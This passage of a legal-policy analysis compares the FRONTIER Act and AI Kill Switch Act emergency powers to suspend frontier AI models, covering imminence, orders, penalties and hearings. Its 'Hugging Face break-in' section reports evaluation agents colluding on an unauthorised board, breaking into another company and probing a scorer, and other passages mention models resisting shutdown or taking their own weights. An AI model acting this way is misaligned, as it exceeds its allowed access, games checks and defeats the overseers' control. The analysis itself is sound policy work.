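On the narrower reading, the disaster itself must be under way or close. Courts usually try to give every word of a statute some effect, and section 8 is headed "Emergency orders". The bill also requires notice to the developer unless "the imminence of the catastrophic risk" rules it out, which makes more sense if imminence concerns time. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court used the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to narrow a very broad statutory definition, and a court could do something similar here. Rep. Trahan's office writes that the Secretary must lift an order once "the risk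 has passed", which suits a temporary danger better than a permanent capability.

Some supporters seem to assume the narrower reading. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of independent AI verifiers, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have tools to close safety gaps early, rather than "only once a catastrophe is imminent". If the broad reading were clearly right, the Secretary would already have a powerful tool to do that.

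The narrower reading is probably nearer to what the sponsors had in mind, but the definition does not secure it.

Older statutes offer a better model. The federal pesticide law defines an "imminent hazard" as a situation in which continued use of a pesticide during the time needed for ordinary cancellation proceedings would be likely to cause unreasonable harm. The Mine Act of 1977 defines "imminent danger" as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before it can be abated. Both definitions depend on whether harm could occur before the remedy takes effect, rather than within a set number of days, and that possibility is the reason an emergency power is needed.

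Congress could write a similar test for AI, under which a risk counts as imminent if the disaster could reasonably be expected before the developer could fix the problem or the government could act by slower means. A weakness that might lead to an attack next month would qualify if it would take three months to fix. A distant danger would also qualify if the step that creates it, such as publishing the model's weights, is about to happen and cannot be undone.

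### Acting before harm or after an incident

The FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to act before anyone is hurt, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to determine first that a covered incident "has occurred".

The Kill Switch Act refers to future danger in its rules for companies. When Homeland Security writes those rules, it must consider requiring companies to be able to slow or stop a system in stages when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. Those words do not appear in the emergency power in the next subsection. A company might therefore have to be able to shut down a system when there is a credible risk of an incident, while the government could not order it to do so until the incident had happened.

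An incident-based trigger has advantages. Investigators can examine what happened, the developer can dispute it, and an official with a grudge will find it harder to fabricate an incident than to claim that one is likely. The trigger also suits dangers that smaller incidents tend to precede. For example, a system that resists a shutdown command may do no immediate damage, but the incident is a good reason to investigate the system and perhaps suspend it.

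A test that requires an earlier incident works poorly for biological weapons, because the first incident may be the catastrophe. If a model gives someone working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, the government needs to act after that capability is discovered but before it is used.

The low minimum for some covered incidents partly makes up for the wait. A statute could also combine the two approaches. It could let the government act on a serious incident without proof of a coming catastrophe, perhaps with milder measures, but require a forecast of great harm before a full suspension.

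### What the Secretary must write down

A finding under the FRONTIER Act must be in writing and state its factual basis and principal reasons. For a provisional order, the Secretary can start with a preliminary determination and make the full finding later.

If the Secretary has published methods "bearing on the finding", such as a procedure for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, the Secretary must also apply them to the developer's work in a technical assessment before making the finding. The Secretary must attach this assessment to the written statement. This would prevent officials from announcing one test in advance and using another when they want a particular result.

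However, section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods. The Secretary must make an assessment only if methods have been published, so publishing careful ones creates extra work and gives developers something to challenge. Congress could remove this incentive not to publish by setting a deadline for the first methods and allowing departures from them only with an explanation. Departures should be possible because some dangers will not fit any existing test.

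The bill also does not require an outside expert to check the assessment, and the finding need not include evidence against the Secretary's view. These requirements would have mattered for the June restrictions, because Amazon's researchers and Anthropic disagreed about what the bypass proved. A useful finding would have had to explain why the government believed one of them. It would also have had to connect the discovery of software flaws with a single incident causing more than $1 billion in damage, which would have been much harder than showing that the bypass worked.

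### Who alerts the Secretary

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on independent verification organizations (IVOs) to alert the Secretary to urgent dangers. An IVO must refer a model if it determines that the model fails to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must do so as soon as practicable and within 72 hours of that determination.

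The 72-hour deadline runs from the IVO's conclusion, not from the first worrying test result, so an IVO can deliberate for three weeks without missing it. The referral does not oblige the Secretary to issue an order or even to reply.

The test for a referral is also narrower than the test for an order. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO could therefore find an imminent catastrophic risk, conclude that the benefits outweigh it, and have no duty to refer the model. The Secretary's power to issue an order has no such balancing test. It would be simpler to require a referral whenever the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk and let the Secretary weigh the benefits.

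Only "very large" developers must retain an IVO. These are companies that, with their affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that there are about five. It points out that the referral is the only mandatory path to an emergency order, although the Secretary can suspend any frontier developer's model. Very large developers would have up to a year to retain an IVO after the government licensed the first one with room for clients, so the emergency power could exist for some time before this warning system was in place.

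IVOs would have mixed incentives. The developer hires them, so they have a reason to avoid raising an alarm that could take its main product off the market, and the bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits if a catastrophe follows. But they could lose their licence if a model they had verified proved to have inadequate precautions.

Other reports could reach the Commerce Department. An IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable assessment no longer holds, and must say whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. These incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control and some deception by a model. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that most of the categories do not require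 any harm. The Under Secretary must review the reports but has no express duty to pass an urgent one to the Secretary. Adding that duty would impose little burden and would cover developers too small to need an IVO.

### Hard cases

#### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions) broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI evaluation that encouraged models to find and exploit software flaws. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, moved to contain them, and disclosed this the next day.

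METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main goal seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover this incident, although Lieu's office cites the incident in support of the bill. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to find a system's flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this exclusion and notes that the breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

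The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that agents inside another company's computers have left any such environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI could say that its evaluation qualified. That the model was unreleased is a weaker objection. A company falls under the Act only if it offers a covered system to outsiders and earns at least $500 million a year from it, but the definition of the technology itself depends only on the cost of the computing power used to develop it.

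The introduced text is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which probably explains the poor fit. Some exclusion for testing is sensible, because developers should be free to look for bad behaviour without risking a shutdown each time they find it. But the exclusion should end when the effects reach somebody outside the test, and one added sentence would be enough to make that change.

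The FRONTIER Act has no such exclusion, and the break-in was a cyberattack by systems that had evaded their developer's control. No reported damage comes near $1 billion, so the Secretary would have had to argue that the break-in revealed a material risk of something far worse. That argument might well have succeeded on the broad reading of "imminent" while OpenAI kept models with the same abilities running. On the narrower reading, it would have weakened once OpenAI contained the agents, unless another dangerous run was likely soon.

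No emergency order could have prevented the attack itself, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until a week after it ended. Better model containment could have helped in July. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsors the act, wanted it to deal with containment as well.

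#### Stolen model weights

A criminal or foreign government that steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer must report the theft as a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the theft is not automatically grounds for an order.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "storage" of a model, so it can include danger from poorly guarded weights. But the Secretary's power depends on a finding about "development, deployment, or internal use", which omits storage, apparently through a drafting oversight. If a company had stopped using a model but kept it on a badly protected server, the Secretary might have no clear ground for an order.

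If a model is stolen, suspending the developer's own service usually does little about the stolen copy. Suspension may still make sense if the thieves can get back into the company's systems, or if the developer is about to train a stronger model on the same insecure machines.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a model that gains access to its own weights without authorisation has caused a loss-of-control scenario, but a person's theft of those weights is not a covered incident, at least until the stolen model does enough unintended damage.

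#### A dangerous capability with no incident

Suppose an assessor finds that a model can guide a competent biologist through making a new pathogen, and that a simple bypass defeats its safeguards. Nobody has tried it outside the laboratory.

The AI Kill Switch Act gives the government no power to issue an order in this case, because only a test has taken place and tests do not count under the Act. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the threat was already imminent, and the judge might want evidence that someone was preparing to use the model.

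The FRONTIER Act fits this case best, although the outcome depends on how a court interprets "imminent". The Secretary would also need to show that the help was not publicly available and that the model materially contributed to the danger. If textbooks gave most of the instructions, the dispute would be over how much the model added, and a controlled comparison of people working with and without the model would be good evidence. The published methods could require such comparisons routinely, because there would be no time to run one in an emergency.

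#### Many small harms

The FRONTIER Act counts only harm "arising from a single incident". If criminals used a model in 10,000 separate frauds that each took $200,000, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. Thirty separate poisonings that each killed two people would not qualify either.

Under the FRONTIER Act, much would depend on what a court counted as a single incident. A computer worm that spread to thousands of companies would probably count, because one attack caused all the damage, but crimes by unconnected people using the same model probably would not. The AI Kill Switch Act does not use the phrase "single incident" for its threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million, so the government could more easily argue for adding up harm from the same kind of conduct. Its "economic damages" also seem to include lost business. That could matter if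 a payment system went down for a day, which might cost companies billions without causing much property damage in the FRONTIER Act's sense.

Leaving out accumulated harm is defensible because police, courts and regulators have time to use their ordinary powers against frauds that build up over a year. A suspension would also take the model away from all its lawful users. Leaving out such harm is harder to defend if it is growing quickly and a single flaw in the model causes all of it.

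### What happened when Congress defined "imminent danger" for drugs

Congress has already tried tightening the standard for a similar emergency power. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can immediately suspend the registration that a doctor, pharmacy or drug company needs to handle controlled drugs, if it finds "an imminent danger to the public health or safety". The Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act first defined those words in April 2016. The agency must now show that the registrant's failure to meet its legal duties creates a "substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse will occur without the suspension.

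John Mulrooney, the agency's chief administrative law judge, argued in the *Marquette Law Review* that the definition made such orders nearly impossible to obtain against manufacturers and distributors. A distributor's pills reach the person harmed through a pharmacy, usually on a doctor's prescription, so it is hard to prove that one company's shipments pose an *immediate* threat. An AI developer can be in a similar position, with a customer, a criminal and several practical steps between its model and a disaster.

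Most of the fall in suspensions came before the law changed, so the yearly counts do not show that the new definition caused it. Lenny Bernstein and Scott Higham of the Washington Post reported in October 2016 that immediate suspension orders had dropped 86%, from 65 in fiscal year 2011 to nine in fiscal year 2014. The annual number was still in single figures in 2017, after the change. The agency was already issuing so few orders that the later counts reveal little about whether the new wording prevented any.

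Former officials told the Post that lawyers at the agency's headquarters had begun to demand stronger evidence before letting cases proceed. A campaign against Florida's "pill mills", clinics that prescribed opioids freely, had also pushed the earlier numbers up, and its end may explain part of the drop. Neither explanation rules out Mulrooney's concern, since a strict definition can make it hard for a more willing agency to return to its old practice.

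For AI, then, the agency's internal standard of proof matters almost as much as the statutory one. The FRONTIER Act's trigger is looser than the 2016 drug definition because it does not require an "immediate threat" or a "substantial likelihood". But a Commerce Department whose lawyers wanted near-certainty could still leave the power unused. Published methods would help here too, by settling before an emergency how much evidence officials need.

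## What an order can require and whom it binds

How much of a developer's work has to stop depends on the danger. If people outside the company can bypass a model's safeguards to get help with pathogens, blocking biology questions may be enough. If a model is breaking into other companies' computers, the developer may have to stop running it altogether, including for its own staff.

### From partial limits to a full shutdown

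The House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict "the whole or any part" of a model's development, deployment or internal use. An order can single out particular people, purposes or channels of access. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An order could make such a limit binding. It could also restrict access by nationality, as the June export controls did, if the Secretary could connect the restriction to an imminent catastrophic risk.

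An order can also depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. The Secretary could forbid all use of a model unless a filter for dangerous biology is running. The developer could then restore the service as soon as the filter worked, without waiting for anyone to amend the order.

The FRONTIER Act allows narrow orders but does not require them. It only requires the Secretary to lift any part of an order that is not needed to prevent the risk. If outsiders are misusing a model, for example, the developer could argue that a ban on internal use achieves nothing, and the Secretary would have to lift that ban if the developer were right. It would be better to apply the same test before issuing the order, because a developer can lose a lot of business while it contests the ban.

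The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the AI Kill Switch Act requires any action ordered by the Secretary of Homeland Security to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The bill's examples are stopping inference (running the model to produce answers), cutting off users, suspending a risky account or pattern of use, and shutting the system down. Anadolu Agency explains that officials could start with milder steps, such as disabling one capability. The bill does not require them to do so, and it mentions the milder steps only in a list of abilities that Homeland Security must consider requiring companies to have.

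| Measure | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Block some users or uses | Yes | Yes |
| Reduce computing capacity | Probably, as a restriction on use | Probably, though the examples of orders omit it |
| Disable one capability | Yes, by barring a purpose or use | Probably, though the examples omit it |
| Move customers to an earlier model | No express power, but an order can leave the earlier model alone | Probably, though the examples omit it |
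| Stop internal use | Yes | Yes, by stopping inference or shutting the system down |
| Stop training | Yes, as part of development | Not mentioned |
| Shut the model down completely | Yes | Yes |

These measures suit different dangers. Reducing computing capacity would slow a swarm of AI agents attacking a company but would hardly hinder a person who needs one good answer about a pathogen. Moving customers to an earlier model works only if that model lacks the same flaw.

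Press accounts of Anthropic's draft, including CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, describe a judge suspending a model and do not mention partial orders.

### What the order must contain

Unlike the letter that Anthropic complained about in June, a FRONTIER Act order would have to describe "with reasonable particularity" the acts, practices or circumstances that create the risk. A developer needs that description to fix the problem or show that there isn't one.

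The order must also describe the restrictions and include a timeline for compliance. The order takes effect when it is served, but the timeline could set different deadlines for different activities. For example, the Secretary might stop new sign-ups immediately but give existing customers three days to move their work.

The criteria for lifting the order deserve the most careful drafting, because the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. If the criteria mention only one known bypass, the developer could fix it and have the order lifted while another remained open. Criteria as vague as "alignment" with U.S. interests, which the Commerce Secretary gave as the aim of the June restrictions, would leave a developer guessing what it had to do. The Act does not require the criteria to be measurable, though a developer can also get an order lifted by showing that the risk has gone.

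If the developer could remove the danger by corrective action, the order must describe that action. The Secretary can still issue an order when nobody knows of a fix. Section 8 gives the Secretary power to suspend or restrict, so the government could not directly command a company to build a new safeguard. But it could keep the restrictions in place until the company built one.

### Who must obey

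The FRONTIER Act applies to any company that has trained a frontier model or started training one, regardless of revenue. Anthropic's proposal is narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind the draft covers a company only if it trains very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A small company with a dangerous model could therefore be exempt.

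A developer might try to escape an order by moving the model to a subsidiary, selling it or asking a partner to run it. Orders under the FRONTIER Act therefore also bind the developer's affiliates, the successors and assigns of both, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them in the suspended activity. The wording of this last category closely follows the federal rule on court injunctions. A cloud company that sold access to the model under a contract with the developer would have to stop once it learned of the order, but a company that already had its own copy and worked independently could continue.

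The definition of "affiliate" appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", so read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition also covers direct control. The mistake might not matter much in an emergency, since a subsidiary that knowingly kept the model running would probably be acting in concert with its parent, but it is easy to correct.

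Only the developer can request a hearing before the Commerce Department or ask the Secretary to lift the order, even though the cloud company would face the same penalties.

### Modified and derived models

Unless it provides otherwise, a FRONTIER Act order covers every model produced by changing the suspended model's weights, including by fine-tuning, merging it with another model, pruning (removing some weights) or quantization (storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines). Without this rule, a developer could briefly retrain a suspended model and release it under a new name.

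A developer can pass on a model's abilities without copying its weights by training a new model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation. The order therefore also covers any model developed after the order is served and "trained, in substantial part," on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations (the numerical patterns inside the model as it works).

The AI Kill Switch Act has no such rule. If a company released an altered version, Homeland Security would have to argue that it was still the same technology or wait for another incident.

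#### A new model trained partly on a suspended model's outputs

Suppose a developer trains a new model on 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), 200 billion of which were generated by the suspended model. Those 200 billion tokens are 2% of the total but 80% of the final training stage, which trains the new model to answer questions and carry out tasks.

The FRONTIER Act does not specify whether "substantial part" refers to the amount of data or its influence. Influence is the better measure, because the rule exists to stop a dangerous ability from passing between models. On that reading, the order would probably cover the new model.

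The new model might still be harmless. If all the borrowed text was about algebra, it may have learned nothing about pathogens. The order would cover it anyway, without any finding that it was dangerous, until the Secretary exempted it. This is defensible as a temporary rule, since the developer knows what it trained on and can test the model faster than the government can, but it would be much less reasonable if the exemption took months.

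If the new model was nine-tenths trained when the order arrived, it is also unclear whether the company "developed" it afterwards. The Secretary could avoid that argument by naming the model in the order.

A rival might also have collected the outputs and trained its own model on them. The order's wording might cover the rival's model, but the order would not bind the rival unless the two companies were acting together. The Secretary would need a separate order, with a finding about the rival's own work.

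The rule could also hinder repairs. Anthropic ended the June dispute by building a new classifier. If a developer trained such a filter mainly on the suspended model's outputs, the filter would be a derived model under the order. A ban on all development would also prevent the developer from fixing the fault by fine-tuning. Orders should normally exempt work on safeguards done under secure conditions.

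### Can the developer carry it out?

#### A model on the developer's own computers

A suspension order is easiest to follow when the developer controls the machines that run the model, because the developer can then cut off access within hours. A partial order is harder to follow if the developer cannot tell the restricted users from the others, as Anthropic could not in June.

Outsiders may have no way to tell whether a company has stopped using a model internally, whereas customers will notice if a public service goes offline. The AI Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to verify compliance through audits, operating data, on-site inspections or other forensic review. It also requires the company to preserve the model's weights and records, which investigators may need. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act contains neither requirement. The FRONTIER Act's outside assessors could help, because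 they would have access to a developer's records at any time, according to Rep. Trahan's office, but only the very large developers must retain an assessor.

#### A model whose weights are public

Under the FRONTIER Act, making a model available for copying counts as deployment, so the Secretary can order a developer not to publish its weights. Such an order is most useful before publication, because afterward the developer can do little more than take down its download page and stop hosting the model.

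A company that downloaded and fine-tuned a published frontier model could arguably be a frontier developer itself, because the original training counts towards the Act's computing threshold. Even then, the Secretary might have to serve orders on thousands of companies, many of them abroad.

An order against the original developer could still make the model harder for casual users to find. It could also cause some harm if users moved from a hosted version with safeguards to an unofficial copy without them.

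The AI Kill Switch Act is poorly suited to models with published weights. It covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar, so a company that only publishes weights is probably outside it. A cloud company that hosts the same model could be covered if it earns enough from the service, even though it did not build the model. Homeland Security must update these definitions every year and consider how developers make weights available, so it could try to extend them to publishers. But publishers cannot shut down copies they do not control, so requiring that ability would in effect ban commercial developers from publishing the weights of their largest models. Congress should decide whether to impose such a ban rather than leave it to an annual update.

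#### A model on which hospitals or utilities depend

The federal government is encouraging essential services to use AI. The June executive order called for binding directives to expand AI-enabled defensive tools across government and critical infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. PolicyRisk's *White House Moves to Fast-Track and Shield U.S. AI Development* lists rural hospitals and local utilities among those that should get easier access to these tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

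Suspending a model that a water company uses to detect intruders could leave the company more exposed to the kind of attack the order was meant to prevent. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden shutdown could put a business's operations at risk unless the business can switch to another model.

Neither bill requires officials to weigh the harm to services that depend on a model when they issue an order. The AI Kill Switch Act mentions disruption to critical infrastructure only as a factor to consider in writing the rules on shutdown capability. Its proportionality test compares the order with the incident, not with the effects on users. After an order, the company must notify users as far as practicable, which may be too late for a hospital with no alternative. The FRONTIER Act does not mention dependent services,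 although the Secretary could exempt them or give them longer to switch.

Exempting essential services such as hospitals makes sense when the danger is misuse by the public, because hospital staff are unlikely to use the model to build a weapon. The case for an exemption is much weaker when the model itself is acting against instructions, since a hospital network may be one of the worst places to leave it running. Congress could require the Secretary to consider the effect on essential services before issuing an order, and require those services to keep a tested backup.

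### Penalties

Anyone bound by a FRONTIER Act order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The Attorney General can also ask a court to enforce the order, without showing the irreparable harm that an injunction normally requires. The developer cannot contest the validity of a final order in that enforcement proceeding.

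A fine of that size would affect companies very differently. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might earn more from a day of continued operation than it would pay in fines for that day. The criminal penalties are therefore important. A person who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. These penalties could apply to an executive who told engineers to keep a suspended model running.

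The AI Kill Switch Act allows fines of up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions and $2 million a day for other violations, but no criminal penalties. Homeland Security must hold a hearing if the company wants one, and must consider the company's culpability and good faith.

The bill also forgives any violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception is reasonable for a late report, but it also covers violations of emergency orders, so a company whose shutdown system failed could leave a dangerous model running for weeks without a fine. Congress should exclude emergency orders from the exception.

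### Compensation for a mistaken order

Neither House bill would compensate a developer or its customers for a mistaken order, and press accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no such payment. A developer that successfully challenges a FRONTIER Act order can get it lifted, but the Act provides no payment for sales lost in the meantime. The bills do not address whether the Constitution would require payment in some cases.

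At $55 million a day, a 45-day suspension of all sales would cost a developer nearly $2.5 billion, even if it had broken no rule. Supporters of compensation can argue that the public should pay part of the cost of its own protection, and that officials would take more care if mistakes cost the government money. Developers might also report problems more readily if a false alarm could not ruin them.

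The best argument against compensation is that it could make an official hesitate in a real emergency. It would also reduce a developer's incentive to make its models safe, and most of the money would go to a few very large companies. Deciding what counts as a mistake is also difficult, because an order may be sensible on the evidence available at the time even if later tests show that the model was harmless. Paying compensation for every such order would penalise the caution that the power is meant to allow.

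The government could avoid much of this by capping compensation and paying it only when a court finds that an order had no reasonable basis or that officials acted in bad faith. Customers have a somewhat better claim to compensation than developers, because they did not create the risk and cannot ask for a hearing. A modest fund for hospitals and utilities that had to switch models at short notice would cost far less than replacing a developer's revenue, and it would make officials less reluctant to suspend a model those services depend on.

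## Provisional orders: acting before the evidence is complete

A provisional order lets the government stop a model while it finds out whether the model is dangerous. When officials first hear of a possible danger, they usually have only part of the evidence, such as one company's test results or signs of an intrusion that nobody has fully traced. Proper testing could take weeks. Leaving the model running during that time exposes people to the danger if it is real, but stopping it causes the developer and its users serious losses for no benefit if it isn't.

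The case for acting first is that wrongly suspending a model is easier to put right than wrongly leaving it available. A developer that loses three weeks of sales can start selling again, whereas nobody can reverse an epidemic or retrieve published model weights. This argument holds only if the government finishes its investigation quickly and lets someone test the result, because otherwise a provisional order is an ordinary suspension based on weaker evidence.

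### The FRONTIER Act's procedure

A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act is based on a preliminary determination, and the full finding comes later. The House of Representatives' text requires the order to state its preliminary basis but sets no minimum amount of evidence. The Secretary of Commerce also does not need a technical assessment at this stage, even if Commerce has already published a relevant test.

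Before issuing the order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a chance to be heard and a chance to fix the problem, known as a chance to cure. The developer might add a filter, withdraw a feature or show that officials have misread the test. In June, for example, Anthropic could have used this stage to answer Amazon's findings before its models went offline.

The bill sets no minimum period for these steps, so a Secretary could send a notice, listen to the developer and serve the order within two hours. Whether that gave the developer a real opportunity would depend on the danger and on how long a fix should take.

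The Secretary can skip notice altogether after determining that "the imminence of the catastrophic risk forecloses such notice and opportunity". The Secretary must put that determination and its basis in writing and serve them with the order. The developer gets a chance to cure "promptly" after the order takes effect, but the bill does not define that period either.

Requiring a written explanation is useful because it makes officials say why they couldn't wait, as well as why they were worried. The weak point is again the word "imminent", because on the broad reading a Secretary might treat every catastrophic risk as too urgent for notice. The exception should depend on whether the disaster could happen during the notice period.

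It is also unclear whether the exception covers cases where notice itself creates the danger. A developer that disagrees with the government might publish the model's weights as soon as it learns that an order is coming. The Secretary could argue that this possibility makes the risk imminent, but the bill would be clearer if it mentioned irreversible steps. In less extreme cases, officials could give a few hours' notice even if they could not give a few days'. Congress could require as much notice as the danger allows, which would discourage the Secretary from treating notice as all or nothing.

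### The hearing

The developer has 10 days after receiving the order to request an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and make a final determination within 30 days of receiving the request. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the Secretary limits or lifts it. Courts generally cannot review a provisional order while it is in force, so this hearing is the developer's main protection in the first weeks.

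The Secretary must give the developer any written explanation for skipping notice, any technical assessment and "all information" relied on in issuing the order. This requirement would have helped Anthropic a great deal, since it saw the documents behind the Pentagon's supply-chain designation only after it sued.

The disclosure duty still has two gaps. Officials need not hand over evidence they had but did not rely on, such as a second test that found no danger. The bill also does not expressly require them to share the results of tests run after the order before the hearing, so a developer could prepare to answer the evidence behind the order and then face new evidence at the hearing. Congress could close both gaps by requiring the Secretary to disclose all relevant evidence, including anything that helps the developer.

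The disclosure duty may also be too broad, because it has no exception for classified information or another company's trade secrets. Other parts of section 8 do allow classified annexes for Congress and redactions in published orders. If the warning came from an intelligence agency, the Secretary might have to choose between revealing a source and relying on weaker evidence. Letting lawyers with security clearances see the secret material would help, but they might be unable to discuss it with the engineers who understand the model.

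#### What "adequate evidence" demands

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order", but the bill does not define adequate evidence. Rep. Trahan's office describes the Secretary's burden as "justifying the order", which sounds more demanding.

The phrase "adequate evidence" most likely comes from government contracting, where officials can suspend a contractor from new federal work on adequate evidence of misconduct. Procurement rules define this as enough information to support a reasonable belief that the misconduct occurred. Debarment, a longer exclusion, generally requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the misconduct more likely than not occurred. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit compared adequate evidence with the probable cause that police need for an arrest. The same court would hear appeals under the FRONTIER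 Act, so it might well interpret the phrase the same way.

Probable cause requires more than a suspicion or an unsupported accusation, but officials can have it and still be wrong. That makes it a sensible standard for a short emergency measure. It is harder to apply to AI, because a contractor is usually suspended over something that has already happened, such as a false invoice, while the Secretary would be trying to prove a risk. Under the two standards combined, the Secretary might need only a reasonable belief that there is a "foreseeable and material" chance of disaster, which is far less than showing that a disaster is likely.

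Even this modest standard should require evidence for each step between the model and the harm. Amazon's test in June covered only the first step, the bypass. To connect the bypass to a catastrophe, the Secretary might have needed a demonstration that the model could find serious flaws that other models missed in widely used software.

A court could also read "adequate" in its ordinary sense, as enough for the purpose. The Secretary would then need stronger evidence to shut down a model entirely than to stop it from answering biology questions. This reading fits the words "supports the order" and the sponsors' summary. It would make the hearing more useful, because the developer could win a narrower order without proving the model safe.

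The bill does not provide another hearing before the Secretary issues a final order, which can last up to twice as long as the provisional order. The Secretary must make a full written finding, but could write it after the hearing and include tests the developer never had a chance to answer. A low standard of proof is easier to defend for the first few weeks than for the months that follow. Congress could require a preponderance of the evidence for the final order, or at least give the developer a short period to reply to new evidence.

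#### Is the hearing officer independent enough?

The Secretary may designate a hearing officer. The bill does not require the officer to come from outside the team that proposed the order, or protect the officer from dismissal for ruling against the order. It also omits the words "on the record", which normally trigger the Administrative Procedure Act's rules for formal hearings. Those rules generally require an administrative law judge to preside unless senior officials do so themselves, and bar investigators from taking part in the decision.

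Even an independent officer would not decide the outcome, because the Secretary makes the final determination. On the most natural reading, the officer hears the evidence and advises the Secretary, who then rules on his or her own earlier decision.

This arrangement is probably constitutional. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate a doctor and then hold a hearing on the same charges. It presumed that the board's members could be fair unless the doctor showed actual bias or an unacceptable risk of it. The procedure may still be weak, because a Secretary who has announced publicly that a model threatens thousands of lives will find it hard to say a month later that the evidence was poor.

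A good reason to let the Secretary decide is that voters can hold an administration responsible for a disaster it failed to prevent, but not a hearing officer they don't know. Congress could keep that responsibility in place and still make the hearing more independent. For example, it could require Commerce to borrow an administrative law judge from another agency, as the department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has done in fisheries cases. The judge would write findings with help from a technical adviser, and the Secretary could reject them only with written reasons. A court reviewing the order later could then examine the judge's findings, which would be more useful than the Secretary's own view of the order.

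### Reconsideration under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act sets out a much faster and less thorough procedure. Under the U.S. House text, a company has 48 hours after an order to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider it. The request does not suspend the order. The Secretary must decide within five days, and if the Secretary does not, the request is considered refused. The company can also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days.

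A company would therefore have an answer, or a deemed refusal, within about a week, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could wait 30 days after requesting a hearing. A week is long enough to correct an obvious mistake, such as an order that names the wrong model or is based on another system's attack.

The procedure is poorly suited to a serious technical dispute. The bill does not require notice before the order, reasons in the order, a hearing, access to the government's evidence, or proof by the government at the reconsideration stage. The Secretary must report the determination behind the order to Congress but not to the company, which might have to request reconsideration without knowing which facts to dispute.

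Treating silence as a refusal helps the company because officials cannot keep it waiting for an answer, but it also lets the Secretary reject a well-supported request without reading it. Lifting the order automatically after five days would be risky if the model were out of control. Congress could instead require a short written answer and let a court treat its absence as a reason to suspend the order.

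### How aviation law reviews the emergency itself

The 48-hour and five-day limits match those in 49 U.S.C. 44709, the law on suspending and revoking aviation certificates. The aviation procedure is much more protective because a separate agency reviews the orders.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificate of a pilot, an airline or another holder. A holder who appeals to the National Transportation Safety Board can normally keep using the certificate until the board decides. The FAA can prevent this by telling the board that there is an emergency and that safety requires the order to take effect immediately.

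The holder then has 48 hours to ask the board to review only the FAA's claim of an emergency, and the board has five days to rule. If it finds no emergency, it must put the FAA's order on hold while the appeal continues. The board must decide the full appeal within 60 days. Congress added the early review in 2000; before then, a holder had to go to a federal appeals court to contest the emergency claim.

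An NTSB judge generally assumes at this stage that the FAA's allegations are true, and asks whether they would make it unsafe to let the certificate holder keep using the certificate during the appeal. The judge can consider evidence about the emergency but does not try the whole case. A false entry in an old logbook, for example, might justify eventually revoking a pilot's certificate but not grounding the pilot immediately.

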